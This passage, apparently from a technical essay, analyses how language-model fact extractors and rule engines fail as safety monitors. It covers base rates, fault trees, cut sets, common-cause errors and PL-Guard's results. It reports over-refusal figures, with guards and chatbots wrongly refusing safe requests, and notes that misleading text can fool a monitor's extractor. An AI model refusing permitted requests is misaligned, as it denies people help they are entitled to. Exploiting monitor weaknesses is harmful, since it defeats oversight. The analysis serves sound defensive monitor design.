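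Lowering the spurious-fact rate b can't fix the low precision. Even if the extractor never produced a spurious fact and the monitor caught all 100 violations, precision would still be about 0.5%. Halving the miss rate a to 1% nearly halves the false alarms and doubles precision to about 1%. Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is likewise the limiting factor for systems that watch computer networks for intruders.

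The three-element consent rule does better. With the mix of harmless files from the last example and the same 100 violations, it would raise about 204 false alarms and catch 94 violations, so nearly a third of its alarms would be real. If every harmless file were a near miss, 4.7% of its alarms would be real. However, the rule would miss six violations instead of two. A monitor that runs many such rules also accumulates false alarms from each one.

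Measured detectors have the same problem. At its working threshold, the logistic regression of Abbasi and colleagues flagged 77% of hijacked runs and 19.2% of harmless ones, close to the false alarm rate of the ten-condition monitor. If 2% of runs are hijacked, 7.6% of its flags are correct, and if one in a thousand is hijacked, only 0.4% are. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless runs. At the 2% rate, it is 11.7% if all the harmless runs are ordinary and 3.9% if they are all hard negatives.

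They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor in which a language model judges each of an agent's actions. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones on AgentDojo, a set of recorded agent runs. Its precision is therefore 32% when 2% of runs are hijacked and, by the same formula, about 2% when one in a thousand is. On a second, synthetic benchmark, it flagged 31.3% of harmless runs, and its precision was 5.4% with 2% of runs hijacked.

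This is often hard to see in published test results because the test sets contain so many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of failing agents, but 144 of its 165 runs were failures. The paper points out that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates. If one run in a hundred failed, a detector that caught every failure but also flagged 10% of successful runs would have a precision of only 9%.

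### How accurate the extractor must be

A company can run the calculation backwards and ask what extractor it needs. Solving the false alarm formula of the approval rule for a gives

a = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

For small F this is close to F/n, so doubling the number of conditions roughly halves the permitted miss rate. The table gives the highest a that meets each target. For a violation rule, the same numbers apply if F is the share of violations missed.

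| Facts in the rule | F = 5% | F = 1% | F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.33% | 0.033% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 0.050% | 0.005% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 0.020% | 0.002% |

The extractor must label 99.9% of true conditions correctly for the ten-condition monitor to hold only one compliant file in a hundred. If one action in a thousand is a violation and the company wants half its alarms to be real, F must be about 0.1%. The extractor may then miss only one true condition in 10,000, which is 1/200 of the 2% miss rate assumed so far.

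The requirement on b is much looser. To release at most 0.1% of the files that break one condition, the monitor needs a b of roughly 0.1%, regardless of the checklist's length. Because of this difference, designers are tempted to tilt the extractor towards "true", as JevAct does. Suppose the tilt lowers a to 0.5% and raises b to 8%. False alarms fall from 18.3% to 4.9% of compliant files, but the monitor releases 7.6% of the files with one broken condition, up from 1.7%.

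Measured accuracy can fall far short of these requirements. *TrialMatchAI* (2025) describes a system that matches patients to clinical trials by checking each eligibility criterion separately. Experts reviewed 950 of its judgements on synthetic patients and found it right on 88.8% of the inclusion criteria that patients met. If 1 − a is 88.8%, a strict rule with ten inclusion criteria would reject about 70% of eligible patients. The judgements came from a fine-tuned version of Phi-4, a small model, so current models probably do better. To reject only 5% of eligible patients, they would have to cut the miss rate from 11.2% to 0.5%.

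*A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) found that demanding a 100% match often excludes patients who may still be eligible, because trials in practice apply fewer constraints than their documents list. This problem would remain even if extraction were perfect. The review cites a study in which giving more weight to the important criteria produced better matches. A safety policy leaves less room for such weighting, since a file that meets nine out of ten conditions may still be a violation.

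### Screening papers criterion by criterion

Researchers writing a systematic review, a survey of all the studies on a question, first screen thousands of titles and abstracts. They usually keep a paper only if it meets every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. This is an approval rule, and rejecting a relevant paper corresponds to a false alarm. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) tested what happens when a program computes this decision from a language model's answers.

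The study used eight models and 1,726 papers from 24 software engineering reviews. In the first version, the model judged every criterion and then made the overall decision itself. In the second, it judged only the criteria, and a program combined the answers with a formula such as "(IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3) AND NOT (EC1 OR EC2)", where IC and EC stand for inclusion and exclusion criteria. Recall here is the share of relevant papers that the system kept.

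| Model | Recall, model decides | Recall, program decides | Precision, model decides | Precision, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
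| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Recall fell for every model except Kimi K2.6, and the average model lost ten more relevant papers (95% confidence interval 4 to 16). GPT-5.5's rise in accuracy from 0.82 to 0.83 is mostly due to rounding, since the difference itself rounds to zero (interval −0.01 to +0.02). GPT-5.5 lost 19 more relevant papers and kept roughly 25 fewer irrelevant ones, and because about four papers in five were irrelevant, the loss barely changed its accuracy.

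On average, the stricter rule did not improve precision. The formulas suggest why. An irrelevant paper that fails one criterion still meets the others, and when the model misses a criterion that a paper meets, it rejects relevant and irrelevant papers at the same rate. These errors leave fewer papers without raising the proportion that are relevant.

The experiment can't show that the computed decision caused the decline, because the prompt changed too. The second version had new instructions on how to interpret the criteria, separate output formats for inclusion and exclusion criteria, and a clearer definition of the probabilities. The first version's responses already contained a judgement on each criterion, so applying the formula to those responses would isolate the effect of the AND.

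The AND also doesn't explain most of the lost papers, since the models kept only 41% of the relevant ones when they made the overall decision directly. *SESR-Eval* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, suggested that useful screening would need a recall above 0.95 at a precision of around 0.50. The 24 reviews have about eight criteria each. If eight criteria are independent, a recall of 0.95 requires a miss rate of at most 0.6% per criterion, while a recall of 0.38 corresponds to about 11%.

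Some of those errors start with the criteria. Several reviews had criteria about a paper's year or journal, which a model cannot read from an abstract. For seven reviews with poor results, Huotala and colleagues deleted such criteria, split compound ones and reworded others. Average recall rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and all eight models lost fewer relevant papers. Deleting a condition that the extractor can't check removes a source of false alarms from an approval rule. In a safety monitor, though, some other part of the system would then have to check that condition.

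In the clinical trial study, by contrast, computing the verdicts helped some models. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of rating the risk of bias in each of five areas: applying the official decision rules to a model's answers, and asking the model for the rating directly. Applying the rules raised agreement with experts from 35% to 58% for Qwen3 32B and from 68% to 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored about the same either way, and none of the eight models compared did worse overall with the rules.

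The difference may come from how the humans reached their verdicts. RoB 2 assessors rate studies with the help of the same decision rules that the program applies, so the program repeats much of what they did. Reviewers who screen abstracts may apply their written criteria more loosely, so a strict AND can produce different verdicts from theirs even when every label is right.

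## Fault trees for a set of rules

Both of the company's rules depend on the recipient's label. The consent rule fires only for an outside recipient, and the release checklist applies only to external releases. If the extractor labels an outside accountant as a colleague, neither rule can stop the file. The formulas for single rules can't show this because they treat each rule separately. Safety engineers analyse such systems with fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted outcome to the errors that can cause it.

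*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) reports that engineers first used the method in 1961 to look for faults in a missile launch control system. The US nuclear regulator began teaching it to staff and contractors in 1975 and published the *Fault Tree Handbook*, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, in 1981. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) is a later version for spacecraft.

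### Gates, events and cut sets

The top event of a fault tree is the outcome that the analyst wants to avoid. The basic events at the bottom are errors that the analyst does not break down any further. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Each tree has a single top event, so a system needs one tree for each kind of failure. NASA reports that analysts drew just three trees for the Minuteman missile: one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor, and a faulty launch.

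The gates in a fault tree describe how errors combine, which is different from how a rule combines facts. The consent rule joins its three elements with AND, but a fault tree for missed violations puts the three misses under an OR gate, because missing any one element keeps the rule from firing.

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a combination that is no longer enough. A minimal cut set with only one event is a single point of failure.

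### A tree for a missed violation

In the payroll example, a spreadsheet with bank details is bound for an outside accountant, and no consent is on record. Suppose that no manager has approved its release either, but the other nine release conditions hold. The file now breaks both rules, so it is sent only if both rules fail to block it. The program applies the checklist only when the recipient's label is "external", and it counts a blank fact as false.

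- The monitor releases the spreadsheet (OR)
  - *parsing*: the program cannot read the extractor's output, so every fact stays blank
  - both rules fail (AND)
    - the consent rule does not fire (OR)
      - *data*: the extractor misses the personal data
      - *recipient*: the extractor labels the accountant internal
      - *consent*: the extractor mistakes a blank template for a signed consent form
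      - *exemption*: whoever wrote the rule exempted suppliers, which the policy does not do
    - the checklist does not hold the file (OR)
      - *approval*: the extractor reports an approval that no manager gave
      - *recipient*: the same event as above
      - *omission*: whoever wrote the checklist left out the manager's approval

Three of these events lie outside extraction. The exemption is a wrong rule, the omission is a fact missing from the list, and the parsing failure is a fault in the hand-over between the extractor and the engine. The parsing failure is included because it can leave the recipient label blank, and a blank label counts as "not external", so neither rule applies.

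Jahanian describes a standard procedure for finding the minimal cut sets. The analyst starts at the top of the tree and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same row of a table, and each input of an OR gate gets its own row. Here, the four ways to silence the consent rule and the three ways to get past the checklist give twelve rows. One row contains *recipient* twice, which reduces to *recipient* alone. The analyst deletes the five other rows that contain *recipient*, because *recipient* alone is enough. The seven remaining rows and the parsing failure make eight minimal cut sets.

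| Minimal cut set | Single point of failure |
|---|---|
| {recipient} | Yes |
| {parsing} | Yes |
| {data, approval} | No |
| {data, omission} | No |
| {consent, approval} | No |
| {consent, omission} | No |
| {exemption, approval} | No |
| {exemption, omission} | No |

When a file breaks two rules, the second rule adds protection against six of the eight combinations, but not against a mislabelled recipient or an unreadable output.

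### A tree for a false alarm

Now the marketing team sends a customer's testimonial to an outside agency. An editor has removed everything that could identify the customer, who had also signed a consent form. All ten release conditions hold, so the monitor should allow the file to be sent. For now, we assume that the extractor correctly labels the agency as external.

- The monitor stops the testimonial (OR)
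  - the checklist holds the file (OR)
    - *condition 1* to *condition 10*: ten separate events, in each of which the extractor misses one release condition
    - *extra*: the checklist contains an eleventh condition that the policy does not, and this file fails it
  - the consent rule fires (AND)
    - *data*: the extractor reports personal data that the file does not contain
    - the consent form has no effect (OR)
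      - *consent*: the extractor overlooks the form
      - *omission*: whoever wrote the rule left out the element about consent

This tree has thirteen minimal cut sets. The ten missed conditions and the extra condition each form a cut set of size one. The other two cut sets are {data, consent} and {data, omission}.

The same AND in a rule therefore turns into different gates, depending on the rule and the top event:

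| | In the tree for a missed violation | In the tree for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AND in a violation rule | OR over missed elements | AND over spurious elements |
| AND in an approval rule | AND over broken conditions wrongly passed | OR over missed conditions |

The lower left entry is hard to see in the payroll tree because the spreadsheet breaks only one release condition, so the AND gate would have a single input and is left out. If the file also contained passwords, the extractor would have to get both conditions wrong for the file to be released.

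A designer can move some events from one tree to the other. If the program held every file whose labels it could not read, *parsing* would move from the first tree to the second, where it would be a twelfth single point of failure.

### Putting numbers on the trees

Suppose that each extraction error has a probability of 2%, each mistake in the rules 1%, and a parsing failure 0.5%, and that all of them are independent. A wrong exemption for suppliers, for example, lets through every file it covers rather than failing at random, so the 1% means that one file in a hundred falls under the mistake.

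The top event occurs if at least one minimal cut set occurs. For three events X, Y and Z, the probability of at least one is

P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) − P(X and Y) − P(X and Z) − P(Y and Z) + P(X, Y and Z)

This is the inclusion-exclusion formula. The single terms count every overlap too often, so the formula subtracts the pairs, which removes the triple once too often, and then adds the triple back. With eight cut sets, the full formula has 255 terms. Grouping the six pairs in the payroll tree avoids most of the work. The probability that both rules fail for reasons other than the recipient or parsing is

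(1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99) × (1 − 0.98 × 0.99) = 4.92% × 2.98% = 0.147%

Adding 2% for the recipient and 0.5% for parsing gives 2.647%. Subtracting the overlaps, about 0.014%, leaves 2.63%, so the monitor releases roughly one such file in 38.

The rare-event approximation ignores overlaps between cut sets. It multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds the products. For the payroll tree, this gives 2% + 0.5% + 0.15% = 2.65%, which is close enough to the exact value for practical purposes.

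It works less well for the testimonial, where the sum is 21.1% and the exact figure is 19.2%. The table shows how the gap grows for the ten missed conditions alone.

| Miss rate per condition | Rare-event sum | Sum minus all pairs | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 18.3% |
| 5% | 50.0% | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 100.0% | 55.0% | 65.1% |

NASA says that the approximation is typically accurate when basic events have probabilities below 0.1, but also tells users to switch to a better method when the cut set probabilities add up to more than 0.1. Only the second test is safe for long checklists. An extractor's 5% miss rate is well below the first limit, but the sum still overstates the false alarms by a quarter. The simple sum works well for reliability engineers because they mostly deal with valves and relays that fail far less often than language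 models misread text.

A better formula costs almost nothing. If Qᵢ is the probability of cut set i, then

1 − (1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂) … (1 − Qₘ)

is never larger than the sum and, for the trees above, never smaller than the exact value. Jahanian credits it to Esary and Proschan. For the testimonial it gives 19.2%, which agrees with the exact figure to the last digit shown.

Adding the probabilities of the cut sets never underestimates the probability of the top event, even when the errors depend on one another. Multiplying error probabilities within a cut set can underestimate that cut set's probability, because errors with a shared cause occur together more often than the product implies. The next section represents shared causes as separate events in the fault tree.

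The tree already contains one kind of dependence, because *recipient* appears twice and is the same event both times. An analyst who entered it as two independent events would calculate that the monitor releases only 0.83% of such files, less than a third of the correct figure. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) therefore defines a fault tree so that gates may share inputs, so it need not be a tree in the mathematical sense. For any two events that are not independent, the paper likewise recommends finding the common cause and drawing it as a shared node.

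### Which fact to improve first

Two measures help a company decide where to spend its effort. Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if a basic event happens, minus its probability if that event does not happen. It tells how much the top event changes for each percentage point taken off the basic event. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing the basic event. These are the values for the payroll tree:

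| Basic event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|
| recipient | 2% | 0.99 | 75% |
| parsing | 0.5% | 0.98 | 19% |
| approval | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| data | 2% | 0.03 | 2% |
| consent | 2% | 0.03 | 2% |
| omission | 1% | 0.05 | 2% |
| exemption | 1% | 0.03 | 1% |

The company should start by reducing the miss rate for the recipient. Halving it would cut missed violations from 2.63% to 1.64%, whereas halving the miss rate for personal data would cut them only to 2.60%. An ordinary program could probably reduce the recipient miss rate by more than half, without a language model, by looking up the address in the staff directory.

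Parsing failures have almost the same Birnbaum importance as recipient errors, because either one alone is enough to release the file. They contribute only a quarter as much to missed violations because they happen a quarter as often. But they may be the easiest to remove, since holding unreadable cases takes one line of code. That change would lower missed violations to 2.14% and raise false alarms by about half a percentage point.

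In the payroll tree, two of the seven basic events account for 94% of the top event's probability. NASA reports a similar pattern in many past analyses, where less than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability.

The ranking holds only for one top event and one kind of file. If a manager had approved the payroll spreadsheet, only the consent rule could stop it. Missing the personal data would then be a single point of failure, as important as missing the recipient (27% each). For the testimonial, each of the ten release conditions contributes about 9.5% of the false alarms. A company would have to draw fault trees for its main kinds of files and weight them by how often each kind occurs and how much harm a wrong verdict does.

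### When one error cancels another

The tree for the testimonial assumed that the extractor labels the agency external. If it mislabels the agency as internal, neither rule applies and the file correctly goes out, however many release conditions the extractor missed. A complete tree would therefore need a correct label as one of its inputs, as in {recipient labelled correctly, encryption missed}. With a 2% miss rate for recipients, the false alarm rate is 0.98 × 19.2% = 18.8%. Halving that miss rate is the company's best step against missed violations, but it would raise the false alarm rate to 19.0%.

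Engineers call a fault tree coherent if every basic event matters and no failure improves the outcome. A tree with NOT gates usually breaks the second condition. Many engineers distrust such trees because a design seems bad if a working part can contribute to an accident. In a rule engine, it is normal for a correct extraction to contribute to a failure, because a spurious fact can trigger a rule only if the extractor also finds the true facts that the rule requires.

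Jahanian works through a leaking gas pipe. If the safety valve fails to close, gas escapes and explodes if it meets a spark. If the valve does close, pressure builds up behind it, and if the relief valve then fails, the pipe bursts next to a permanent flame. So there are two routes to an explosion:

{leak, valve fails, spark} and {leak, valve works, relief valve fails}

If each failure has a probability of 5%, the exact probability of an explosion is 0.250%. The usual shortcut deletes "valve works", because a working valve is almost certain, and gives 0.262%, a slight overestimate that errs on the side of safety. The Esary-Proschan formula, applied to the two routes with "valve works" kept in, gives slightly less than the exact value, so it is no longer an upper bound. The valve can't both fail and work, so the two routes never occur together, but the formula still subtracts a probability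 for their overlap.

Negation also changes the list of cut sets. The general term for a minimal combination of failures and successes is a prime implicant, and the gas pipe has a third one, {leak, relief valve fails, spark}. These three cause an explosion whether or not the other valve works. To list it, a program must search for all prime implicants rather than only simplify the original expression.

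The deleted successes matter more when there are many of them. A spurious approval does harm only if the extractor labels nine release conditions correctly, and the payroll tree left this requirement out. At a 2% miss rate, all nine labels are correct in only 83% of cases, so the tree overstates the probability of every pair containing *approval* by about a fifth. This barely affects the total because those pairs contribute little to it.

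Importance measures can go wrong more seriously. Suppose the consent is now on record, and the company adds a rule that salary data sent internally may go only to the payroll team. The accountant is still external, and no manager has approved. If the extractor labels the accountant external, the monitor releases the file only if the extractor also reports a spurious approval. If it labels the accountant internal, the monitor releases the file only if the extractor also wrongly places the accountant on the payroll team. This has the same structure as the gas pipe. If both spurious facts have a rate of 2%, the monitor releases 2% of such files regardless of the recipient label's accuracy, so the label's Birnbaum importance is zero. If spurious approvals occur at 5% and spurious team membership at 1%, the importance is negative, and each percentage point cut from the label's miss rate adds 0.04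 percentage points to the rate of missed violations.

The zero is misleading, as *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems* (Andrews and Beeson, 2003) explains. Birnbaum's measure should give the probability that a component is critical, meaning that the outcome depends on it. In a system with negation, a component can be critical because breaking it would cause a failure or because repairing it would. Andrews and Beeson calculate the two probabilities separately and add them. For the recipient label, each is 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96%, so the label decides the outcome in nearly 4% of cases, half of them in each direction. When repairing a part could cause a failure, Andrews and Beeson advise repairing the other faults first rather than leaving the part unreliable. For the monitor, that means reducing spurious approvals before improving the recipient label.

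### PL-Guard: many facts in short rules

PL-Guard, a system by Chatterji and colleagues, is a useful test case because its facts, rules and results are all public. The chatbot it guards, Microsoft's Phi-3 with 14 billion parameters, first drafts an answer. For each fact on a list, a language model then reads the request and the draft and scores how likely "True" is as the next word compared with "False". ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules over uncertain facts, uses these scores to calculate a probability for each rule.

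The main version has 16 facts and 13 rules, and each rule joins one fact about the request with one about the draft. Eight rules describe unsafe compliance, such as a request about weapons answered with step-by-step instructions. Five describe over-refusal, such as a harmless history question that the chatbot declined. If any unsafe-compliance rule has a probability above 0.5, PL-Guard recommends refusing or rewriting. Otherwise, if any over-refusal rule is above 0.5, it recommends answering helpfully. If no rule is above 0.5, the draft can stand. The chatbot then writes the final answer with this recommendation in its prompt.

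The rules often share facts. "The response provides steps or tactics" is part of four unsafe-compliance rules, and "the response refuses" is part of all five over-refusal rules. One of the 16 facts, "the response offers a safe alternative", appears in no rule, so errors in it cannot affect the verdict.

We can draw a small fault tree if we count a fact as missed when its score is too low for its rules to fire. Suppose a draft gives both steps and specific materials for building a weapon. Three rules should fire, which are wrongdoing with steps, weapons with steps, and weapons with materials. PL-Guard misses the violation only if none of them fires. The minimal cut sets are {weapons, wrongdoing}, {weapons, steps} and {steps, materials}, so missing one fact is not enough to miss the violation. If the draft gives steps but no materials, only the first two rules apply, and missing the steps becomes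 a single point of failure.

The smallest version the researchers tested has four facts and only one rule for unsafe compliance, which applies when the request is harmful and the response gives harmful instructions. If the system misses either fact, it misses the violation. Going from 4 facts to 16 keeps the rules just as short and adds other ways to trigger the same alarm, so it can remove single points of failure. The formulas for long rules don't predict harm from this change, because they depend on the number of facts in a rule, not in the whole policy.

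The results fit this. XSTest is a benchmark of 250 safe requests, many of which only sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. A separate model, Qwen3.5, judged the final answers.

| Facts | Rules | Safe requests wrongly refused | Unsafe requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16.4% (41) | 2.0% (4) |
| 8 | 5 | 16.0% (40) | 1.5% (3) |
| 16 | 13 | 14.4% (36) | 0.5% (1) |
| 24 | 21 | 14.4% (36) | 0.5% (1) |

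More facts did not hurt. Whether they helped is less certain, since the improvement in unsafe compliance amounts to three requests out of 200.

More rules should bring more false alarms, because any one of them can fire by mistake. PL-Guard limits this by using only the highest rule probability for its verdict. ProbLog could also calculate the probability that at least one rule holds, but that probability grows with the number of rules. Eight independent rules at 0.1 each would give 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, which crosses the threshold even though the highest single probability is only 0.1. Using the highest probability doesn't protect against a confident mistake, since one rule wrongly scored at 0.9 is enough to trigger the alarm, and a longer list has more rules that could be scored that way.

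Here is the 16-fact version beside the alternatives:

| Method | Safe requests wrongly refused | Unsafe requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without a guard | 2.0% (5) | 22.0% (44) |
| Policy in the chatbot's prompt | 33.2% (83) | 0.0% (0) |
| Language model as judge | 5.2% (13) | 6.0% (12) |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% (36) | 0.5% (1) |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and caused 23 more wrongful refusals. Without a guard, the chatbot refused 5 safe requests, so at least 31 of PL-Guard's 36 wrongful refusals were introduced after the draft. Spurious facts could have triggered an unsafe-compliance rule. But the chatbot also receives the rule probabilities when it rewrites its answer, and it may have refused even when the guard raised no alarm. The scores cover only final answers, so they can't distinguish between these causes. A full fault tree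 for PL-Guard would need a basic event for the chatbot not following the guard's recommendation.

### Probabilities of facts and rates of error

Chatterji and colleagues report the scores behind two decisions. In one, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the draft response refused. PL-Guard gave 0.867 to "the response refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign", and ProbLog returned 0.539 for over-refusal. The product of the two PL-Guard scores is 0.538, which matches apart from rounding. The over-refusal score was just above the threshold, so the chatbot answered the question.

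ProbLog multiplies the two scores because it assumes that its basic facts are independent, as *DeepGraphLog for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) explains. Without that assumption, the same scores would allow the probability that both facts hold to be anywhere from 0.488 to 0.621. This range includes the threshold of 0.5, so the recommendation in this case depended on the assumption. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, stress that independence is a modelling choice and that other kinds of model can represent facts that depend on one another. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that assuming independence also biases networks trained through logical rules towards overconfidence. Their proof does not apply directly to PL-Guard, which does not train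 its extractor that way.

Multiplying scores also makes a fixed threshold stricter as rules get longer. Two equally likely facts need a score of 0.71 each for the rule to reach 0.5, and ten would need 0.93 each. PL-Guard's rules are too short for this to matter much, but a ten-condition checklist built the same way would hold back many compliant files because the extractor was slightly unsure about them.

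The second decision concerned a request for another person's official record, which XSTest classes as unsafe. The scores were 0.060 for a harmful request and 0.107 for a harmful response, and their product is 0.006. Over-refusal came to 0.531 × 0.469 = 0.249. Neither rule reached 0.5, so the draft became the final answer, which directed the user to the responsible government office. Raising either of the two low scores to 1.0 would not have changed the outcome, because the product would have been at most 0.107. The researchers propose new facts about other people's records and the user's authorisation, so they attribute the case partly to omissions from the list of facts. They concede that the answer was arguably safe.

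These scores differ from the rates a and b in a fault tree. A score of 0.621 estimates how likely the fact is to hold in one request, while an error rate is measured over many cases where the truth is known. Suppose a perfectly calibrated extractor gives a score of 0.9 to 100 cases, of which 90 are true, and 0.2 to another 100, of which 20 are true. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses 20 of the 110 true facts, so a is 18%, and reports 10 of the 90 false ones as true, so b is 11%. Neither rate can be calculated from a single score, and both depend on the threshold.

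PL-Guard's scores are not calibrated, as its designers acknowledge, so facts scored 0.621 may not be true 62% of the time. Multiplying probabilities in ProbLog assumes that the facts are independent given what the model has read, whereas multiplying them in the fault tree assumes that the model's mistakes are independent. Even if a refusal and a harmless context were unrelated in the world, one misleading phrase such as "blow up" could make the model misjudge both.

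## Common causes and the beta factor

Several things, such as a misleading phrase, can make an extractor get many facts about the same file wrong. Nuclear engineers have long dealt with the same problem in pumps, valves and generators, which they call common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines this as the failure of several components from a shared root cause. Plants install duplicate equipment for safety, but a second pump is of little use if whatever stops the first one stops it too.

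### Why extraction errors coincide

The most obvious shared cause is the model, since one model usually labels every fact. If it reads tables badly, it may get the version number, the release label and the employees' dates of birth wrong in the same spreadsheet. The prompt can also cause shared errors, since an instruction to answer "true" unless the text shows otherwise pushes all ten release conditions towards true whenever a file contains little information.

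Other causes lie in the document. If a program shortens long email threads before the extractor reads them, it may remove the request for the file, the manager's approval and the customer's consent all at once. Even if the thread is complete, it may discuss two files with similar names, and the extractor may apply everything people agreed about the other file to today's file.

An ambiguous definition can also cause errors in several facts. If the policy doesn't say whether a subsidiary counts as part of the recipient's firm, the extractor may get the conditions on the confidentiality agreement, the address and other clients' material all wrong whenever a file goes to a subsidiary.

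A model update can make errors coincide in time. Suppose the extractor has a 1% error rate on each of three facts for eleven months of the year, but a faulty update raises it to 13% for the other month, for an average of 2%. Even if errors are independent within each month, the extractor gets all three facts wrong in 0.018% of the year's cases, 23 times as often as with a steady rate of 2%.

Text that somebody has written to mislead the extractor is also a common cause, because one passage can affect several labels.

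Often two things must go wrong before components fail together. The IAEA guide gives the example of a pump whose control cabinet was not sealed properly by maintenance staff. The bad seal did no harm until a steam leak made the room humid, and the damp cabinet then caused the pump to fail. The guide calls the bad seal a conditioning event and the leak a trigger event. In the file monitor, a length limit does no harm until a long thread arrives. The company can deal with this cause by either raising the limit or having a person check long threads.

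The guide also separates defences that prevent failures from defences that stop one cause from reaching every component. If different crews maintain different pumps, they may make just as many mistakes, but one crew's mistake no longer affects all the pumps. Asking about each release condition in a separate prompt might work the same way. The error rate for single facts might not change, but a badly worded instruction would affect only one fact.

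### The beta-factor model

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, describe the beta-factor model as one of the oldest models of common-cause failure. Let Q be the probability that the extractor makes an error on one fact, which is a for a missed fact and b for a spurious one. The beta factor, β, is the share of these errors that come from a cause striking every fact in the group. The model splits Q into two parts:

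independent part = (1 − β)Q

shared part = βQ

At Q = 2% and β = 0.1, each fact has a 1.8% chance of an independent error, and there is a 0.2% chance that all the facts in the group are wrong together.

To put this into a fault tree, the analyst replaces each basic event with an OR gate, as Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, explain. The inputs are the component's own failure and the shared failure. For the manager's approval, that gives:

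- the extractor reports an approval that no manager gave (OR)
  - *approval alone*: 1.8%
  - *shared cause*: 0.2%

*Shared cause* is a single event that appears under the gate of every fact in the group, just as *recipient* appeared twice in the payroll tree.

In the payroll tree, *approval* could well share a cause with *consent*, the blank template taken for a signed form, because an extractor that is too lenient with paperwork may make both mistakes. When all errors are independent, errors other than mislabelled recipients and unreadable outputs make both rules fail in 0.147% of cases. If β is 0.1 for *approval* and *consent*, the figure rises to 0.33%, because *shared cause* is now a single point of failure. The total rate of missed violations rises only from 2.63% to 2.81%, since mislabelled recipients and unreadable outputs account for most of it. But a company that had already fixed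 those two problems would have more than twice as many missed violations as it expected.

The IAEA guide advises analysts to model specific shared causes explicitly where possible, and to use a parameter such as β only for the remainder. At the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, for example, analysts found that steam could disable all three pumps of a backup water supply, even though a turbine drove one and electric motors drove the other two. They gave this mechanism its own term in the fault tree. The *parsing* event in the payroll tree is also an explicit common cause. If the company knows how often its program truncates email threads, it should add truncation as another event and exclude it from β to avoid counting it twice.

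### Opposite effects on the two verdicts

Take a file that fails three release conditions. If the errors are independent and Q is 2%, the probability that the extractor wrongly passes all three is 0.02³, or 0.0008%. With β = 0.1, it is

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³ = 0.2% + 0.0006% ≈ 0.2%

If only a tenth of the errors share a common cause, this outcome is therefore 250 times as likely. The monitor releases slightly fewer files than that, because the extractor must also label the other seven conditions correctly.

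The monitor lets a compliant file go only if neither the shared cause nor any of the ten independent misses occurs, so the probability of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − βQ) × [1 − (1 − β)Q]^10

This falls from 18.3% with independent errors to 16.8% at β = 0.1 and 10.5% at β = 0.5. The extractor misses nearly as many conditions as before, but the misses are concentrated in fewer files.

| β | Two broken conditions both passed | Three broken conditions all passed | Compliant file held (ten conditions) |
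|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.0008% | 18.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.06% | 0.02% | 18.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.23% | 0.20% | 16.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Positive dependence, where errors occur together more often than chance would predict, makes wrong verdicts more likely when they require several errors and less likely when any one error is enough. Under the three-element consent rule, a β of 0.5 would lower missed violations from 5.9% to 3.9%. It would also raise false alarms from 0.04% to about 1% on files like the canteen menu, where a false alarm requires two spurious facts.

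As β rises from 0 to 0.1, false alarms fall by less than a tenth, while the triple error becomes 250 times as common. This increase matters less to a company whose violations mostly break only one condition, because the monitor misses about 2% of those whatever the value of β.

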